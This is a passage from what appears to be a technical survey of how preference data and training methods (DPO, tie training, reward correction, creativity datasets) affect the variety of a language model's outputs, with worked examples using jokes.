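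Developers usually fill a candidate set by sampling responses independently. When the researchers did this with sets of four, only 15% of the sets contained at least one response with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one with survival values. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect. The researchers then asked a model to write all four responses at once, using the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt doesn't mention either. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

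To test whether better candidate responses improve training, the researchers built three datasets from the opening prompts in PRISM. The first used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used sets of responses that Llama generated together. A GPT-4o judge then chose the response closest to a given value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on each dataset with several methods, including SFT and DPO, and had the same judge compare each trained model with its original. With the first two datasets, the trained models won about as often as expected by chance. With the third, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time, so varied sets from one model were more useful for training than independent samples from 21 models.

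This experiment shows that a model can learn a taste in training only if the candidates differ in the relevant way. It involved no human choices. It measured whether a model could move toward one value, not whether its answers varied, so a model that always gives the traditional answer would score well.

The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three responses that a model had written together and one ordinary response from Llama. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice. The dataset is larger than PRISM, which has 27,172 comparisons, and a widely used dataset from Anthropic, which has 169,352 by 115 people.

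Varied candidates give raters the missing alternatives but don't change what raters like. They could even make a typicality bias more visible in the data. If varied candidates doubled the usual gap in log-likelihood between two responses, the HelpSteer estimate implies that the more probable one would win 67% of the time instead of 59%. Rewarding novelty therefore requires other changes to data collection as well.

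A model's own range also limits this method. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models to write several varied stories at once. The stories varied more than those from single requests, but still much less than the base models' stories. Springer and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on more example answers reduced variety further, which preference data can't undo by itself. They propose training a model to plan a story's topic and other features before writing it, and protecting the planning step from fine-tuning. This closed about 85% of the gap in story variety in their largest model, which has 2.5 billion parameters.

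People could write some of the candidate answers instead. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tests how many distinct good answers a model can give. Its researchers wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts. They all worked or studied at the same institution, yet their answers were more diverse than those of most leading models at the time.

### The people who judge them

Most preference data has only one or a few raters per comparison. When two jokes each win half the time, the developer can't tell whether raters were indifferent or split into two groups with strong, opposing tastes. Having several raters per prompt can show the difference, especially if they also say how strongly they feel. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, and Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each response to their open-ended prompts.

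Even 25 raters give only a rough estimate of preferences on a single item. If 60% of the population prefers the latte joke, the share in a sample of 25 will typically be off by about ten percentage points. It takes about 100 raters to reduce the typical error to five points. Dense ratings are therefore better for studying how often people disagree than for measuring the exact split on each prompt.

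Repeated judgments of the same prompt are also expensive. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a comparison took five minutes, ten judgments on each of the 2,582 prompts would take about 2,150 hours and cost between $60,000 and $194,000 in pay. The same money would buy one judgment on ten times as many prompts.

Recruiting many raters keeps different tastes from being averaged together only if the developer models those tastes separately. In the earlier example of three groups with different favorites, the pun wins every comparison however many people vote. To reflect all three tastes, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each group, or train the assistant to give each kind of joke some of the time. The Community Alignment dataset records which rater made each choice, which makes both possible.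 Its release paper doesn't report training a model on the human choices, so it doesn't show that training on them makes outputs more varied.

A representative sample covers more tastes than a small pool of contractors, but if people in every group tend to prefer familiar text, it will only measure that preference more accurately. Experts are a better choice if ordinary raters overlook clichés, since trained writers have objected to AI prose that the public accepted. But relying on experts would replace the public's range of tastes with the tastes of one profession, and experts may cost more per hour.

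### The question raters answer

Raters can rank responses or score each one. Lambert describes a common way to turn scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. If raters scored novelty and value separately, a developer could instead pair responses of equal value and record the more novel one as the winner. This would reward novelty directly and help separate a bias against unfamiliar text from a judgment of quality.

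Separate scales for novelty and value work only if raters can judge the two independently. Raters can score text higher on qualities such as truth or intelligence because it is easy to read, and the same could happen with value. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model trained on separate human scores for novelty and value gives more varied answers than one trained on ordinary preference choices.

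Rating whole sets of responses lets raters see repetition that they miss when they judge one response at a time. The closest working example is *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), which used GPT-4o as the judge. When asked which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, GPT-4o chose the second set 87% of the time, even after the researchers had randomly swapped the sets. The researchers then had it score each set separately on a five-point scale and averaged five runs. They also told it not to count nonsense as diversity, an instruction that human raters would need too.

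The usual reward formula gives each response its own reward, so a single rating for a set doesn't fit it. One solution is to reward each response by how much the set's rating drops when that response is removed. Suppose raters give 2 out of 5 to a set with three police-report jokes and one latte joke. If they give 1 without the latte joke and still give 2 without any one of the police-report jokes, the latte joke gets 1 point and each police-report joke gets 0. This takes five ratings for a set of four jokes, which is much more work than choosing one of the four. Nobody appears to have trained a language model on human ratings of sets and reported how varied its outputs became.

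### Permission to call a tie

A rater who finds two responses equally good but has to choose one may fall back on the more familiar one. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a form with four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option helps distinguish a pair of stale jokes from a pair of excellent ones. But the instructions also direct raters to consider fluency, length and formatting when responses are otherwise tied, which encourages them to choose the one that is easier to read.

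Ties are common when responses are close. In the human preference data that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes, pairs with a nearly even split among decisive votes had a median tie rate of 21.1%. Developers often throw these ties away. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs of similar quality before DPO. They tested two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties a probability of their own. The version by Davidson, from 1970, is easy to write down if evenly matched responses tie half the time:

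```
s1 = exp(r1),  s2 = exp(r2)

P(1 beats 2) =  s1 / ( s1 + s2 + 2√(s1 × s2) )
P(tie)       =  2√(s1 × s2) / ( s1 + s2 + 2√(s1 × s2) )
```

Suppose familiarity adds 0.35 to a response's reward, as the HelpSteer estimate implies for a typical pair of equally correct responses:

| | More typical response wins | Tie | Less typical response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 58.7% | | 41.3% |
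| Ties allowed | 29.6% | 49.6% | 20.8% |

If the developer discards the ties, the more typical response still wins 58.7% of the remaining comparisons, so the tie button hasn't reduced the bias. Fitting Davidson's model recovers the same reward difference of 0.35. If the developer instead keeps the ties in ordinary DPO and labels each one at random, the more typical response wins 54.4% of the time, which halves the reward difference. But under this model, random labeling also halves every other reward difference, including those that reflect real differences in quality. The effect on the ideal solution is the same as doubling the KL penalty β.

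Chen, Yang and colleagues found something similar in experiments on translation and summarization. Adding nearly tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the models closer to their starting point but made them worse at the task, while the tie-aware versions avoided that loss. The researchers didn't measure how varied the outputs were.

A tie button could still remove a typicality bias if raters pick the more familiar joke only when they find two jokes equally good and must choose one. The reward formula instead treats familiarity as a bonus that a rater always feels. An experiment could distinguish these accounts by randomly giving half the raters a tie button and estimating α from the decisive choices in each group. A much lower α in the group with the button would mean that familiarity had mostly acted as a tiebreaker.

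Software can also look for ties in data that doesn't record them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair is a tie and reduces the pair's influence on training accordingly. In a dataset with several raters per pair, the average estimate was 8.1% when raters agreed unanimously and 10.0% when most of them called a tie. Because this difference is small, the method is a poor substitute for asking raters whether a pair is a tie.

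### Training on pairs that are equally good

Ties can be more useful if the developer chooses them deliberately. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study how preference training comes to reward features unrelated to quality. This can happen because winning responses have more of such a feature on average, or because the feature correlates with a quality that raters value. In their mathematical model, the problem persists even with unlimited data.

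An assistant could learn to prefer predictable text even from raters who judge only quality, if better responses also tend to be more predictable. In the same simplified setting, this preference does not arise if raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the trained model can represent everything they value. The risk is greatest when the trained model captures raters' reasons incompletely, which is likely for something like humor.

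Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the unwanted feature, and labels each response as the winner half the time. If m is the difference in reward that the model currently gives the two responses, the average loss on such a pair is:

```
loss = −½ × [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ],    where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

m = 0:  0.69        m = 1:  0.81        m = 2:  1.13
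```

The loss is lowest when the model gives both responses the same reward. Since the responses are equally good, the model can do this only by giving less weight to their other differences, such as how predictable the wording is.

One experiment tested the effect of adding ties to the training data of a small Llama model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice, but irrelevant details such as the street number correlated with quality in the training data. When the test data reversed this correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary training and 87% after training with an added 30% of ties. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed around 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000, which supports the claim that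 more ordinary data doesn't help.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a developer needs fewer ties if they choose those where the model's scores differ most. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversal, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. For jokes, these would be pairs that are equally funny but that the model scores very differently. This method could also select pairs wrongly labeled as ties, since a large difference in score may mean that one item is better.

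Both teams leave open how to find real ties, and typicality bias makes this especially difficult. If raters decide which responses are equally good, those drawn to familiar text will rate a familiar joke above an equally funny strange one, and the pair won't be counted as a tie. The blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges that the method doesn't help find equal pairs and that choices between near-equals are the easiest to corrupt. Slower judgments by several people would be a better source of ties than quick ones, but only to the extent that careful reading weakens the bias.

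Training on ties can't restore variety that the starting model has lost, because responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. Neither study measures the variety of a model's outputs.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further by setting a target for how often the model should use each successful option. It raises the starting model's probabilities for these options to the power 0.5, which makes them more even, whereas typicality bias raises probabilities to a power above 1. For the four coffee jokes, a power of 0.5 would turn probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16.

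In tests on agents that navigate simple worlds and shop on a simulated website, the method led to more successes and a wider range of successful strategies than the alternatives, including ordinary and tie-aware DPO trained on the same data. This is evidence that a developer can preserve variety by treating several options as winners. In these tasks, however, the environment shows whether an attempt succeeded, so these tests don't address how to decide which jokes are equally good.

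### Judgments people have already made

Psychologists have collected creativity ratings for decades, and they ask for creativity directly in their instructions. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 creativity tests into a dataset called MuCE. The tasks include inventing uses for objects, writing metaphors and solving everyday problems. Between 2 and 75 people rated each response. Because people wrote the responses, the dataset avoids the narrow range of candidates that models produce.

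From the English part, the researchers made 42,058 pairs in which the response with the higher creativity score wins. They trained a Llama model and a Mistral model, each with seven to eight billion parameters, using a version of DPO that gives some pairs more weight:

```
weight of a pair = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality
```

The scores all describe the winning response. Diversity is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt, surprise is its perplexity under another language model, and quality is its score from an existing reward model. The developer sets a, b, c and d. The formula doesn't reverse anyone's judgment, because an unusual response gets extra weight only if people had already rated it the more creative of the two. This partly guards against rewarding gibberish.

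Ismayilzada and colleagues report that the resulting models produced more novel, diverse and surprising text than GPT-4o and than the same models after SFT alone or ordinary DPO, while quality remained high. They found this with both automatic measures and human evaluation, and also report gains on *NoveltyBench*. Of the approaches that start from human ratings, this one has the clearest evidence of more varied output. Ordinary DPO on the same ratings did less well, so the extra weights explain part of the gain. The human evaluation and *NoveltyBench* results are more convincing than the automatic measures, which resemble the scores used in training.

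MuCE covers the range of tastes less well. The researchers dropped raters whose scores carried little information about the quality the other raters seemed to be measuring, and combined the remaining ratings into a single creativity score. The filtering removes careless raters, but it could also remove someone whose taste is consistent and unusual.

A much larger collection uses choices that people made in the course of their work or leisure. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, released CreativePreferences in October 2026. It contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields, including fiction, humor, journalism and mathematics. The judgments come from three sources:

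- **Gatekeepers** accept or reject a text. Examples include publishers offering book deals and the television program *Saturday Night Live* deciding whether to air a sketch.
- **Expert curators** select the best items from a pool, for example for a prize or a magazine's list of recommendations.
- **Communities** vote, for example by upvoting jokes and stories on Reddit.

Editors and prize juries may read hundreds of submissions, so they can notice that a story resembles the last ten. A rater who sees only one pair can't, so the choices of editors and juries could correct for the fault of judging responses one at a time. Community voters have less of this advantage, and adding up their votes may favor what most people find acceptable. Editorial choices and community votes also reflect things outside the text, such as an author's reputation or the hour of posting, and the researchers try to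 identify and remove these influences.

The researchers also tested how much of these preferences people can put into words, which matters for any plan to score novelty on a separate scale. In every field, a model trained directly on the texts and choices predicted preferences better than written criteria did, and the gap was among the largest in creative writing. Human annotators linked the gap to work that was novel, clearly written and surprising. The models captured less of the unstated preferences as the researchers put more emphasis on written criteria. A scoring guide for novelty may therefore miss some of what makes a text feel fresh.

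Spangher and colleagues train models to predict preferences but don't use them to train a model that writes. Rewards based on editors' choices might make an assistant's writing more varied, but this is untested, and the model could instead converge on whatever wins prizes most reliably.

### Subtracting typicality from the reward

If raters do have a typicality bias of known size, a developer could leave the data alone and remove the bias from the rewards:

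```
corrected reward = learned reward − α × (log-likelihood per token)
```

Log-likelihoods are negative, so the correction adds more to the reward of less probable text. The developer has to use the per-token average, as in the HelpSteer estimate of α, because a correction based on the total would train the model to ramble.

The correction is exact only if α contains nothing but bias. If part of it comes from raters' reasonable dislike of incoherent text, subtracting it removes that dislike as well. Take three invented responses to a request for a joke:

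| | Log-likelihood per token | Learned reward | Corrected reward (α = 0.57) | Corrected, with a quality floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock joke | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Fresh joke | −2.0 | 0.8 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Scrambled words | −7.0 | −1.5 | 2.49 | −1.5 |

The correction ranks the fresh joke above the stock one, as intended, but it ranks the scrambled words above both. Gibberish benefits most because the estimate of α comes from ordinary responses, which usually differed by about 0.6 nats per token, while the correction applies it to gaps of five or six. The reward model may also have seen too little gibberish in training to score it reliably.

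The formula for the trained model's exponent γ shows how serious the error can be. If the raters' true bias is zero and the developer subtracts 0.57 anyway, then for 20-token jokes of equal length and usefulness:

```
γ = 1 − 0.57 / (β × 20)

β = 0.1:   γ = 0.72
β = 0.01:  γ = −1.85
```

At 0.72, the model varies its jokes a little more than the base model does. At −1.85, it prefers whichever joke the base model is least likely to produce. The weaker the KL penalty, the more the result depends on having the right α.

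A quality floor limits the damage by applying the correction only to responses that pass a separate check. In the table, the scrambled words fail the check and keep their low reward. A developer could also cap the correction, for example by no longer increasing the bonus once a response's log-likelihood falls below −3 per token. GX-Chen and colleagues' method uses a similar threshold.

The floor then has to separate strange but good jokes from broken ones. Most rare wording in AI text is not creative by professional writers' standards, so a lenient check would let through many failures. An AI judge that favors predictable text would reject good jokes along with bad ones and bring the bias back. It would probably be safer to have people check only whether a response makes sense, not whether it is the better one.

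The developer also has to choose a model for measuring typicality. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models may favor the style of particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, because those families produced much of the training data. The paper detects this by comparing a text's likelihood under one model with its likelihood under several others. Subtracting the likelihood under Llama alone might remove a preference for Llama's style but leave a general preference for familiar text. Averaging the likelihood over several unrelated base models would reduce this problem.

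The direct evidence for correcting rewards comes from image generation. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing some of the reward model's biases from the rewards used to train an image generator preserved variety in its images. The nearest results for text come from methods that reweight preference pairs or change which pairs are used. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite one by Lanchantin and colleagues, which selects pairs using a measure of diversity and increased the variety of outputs with little loss of quality. Nobody appears to have estimated how much weight human raters give to typicality, subtracted that effect from the rewards, and measured how varied the trained language model's outputs were.
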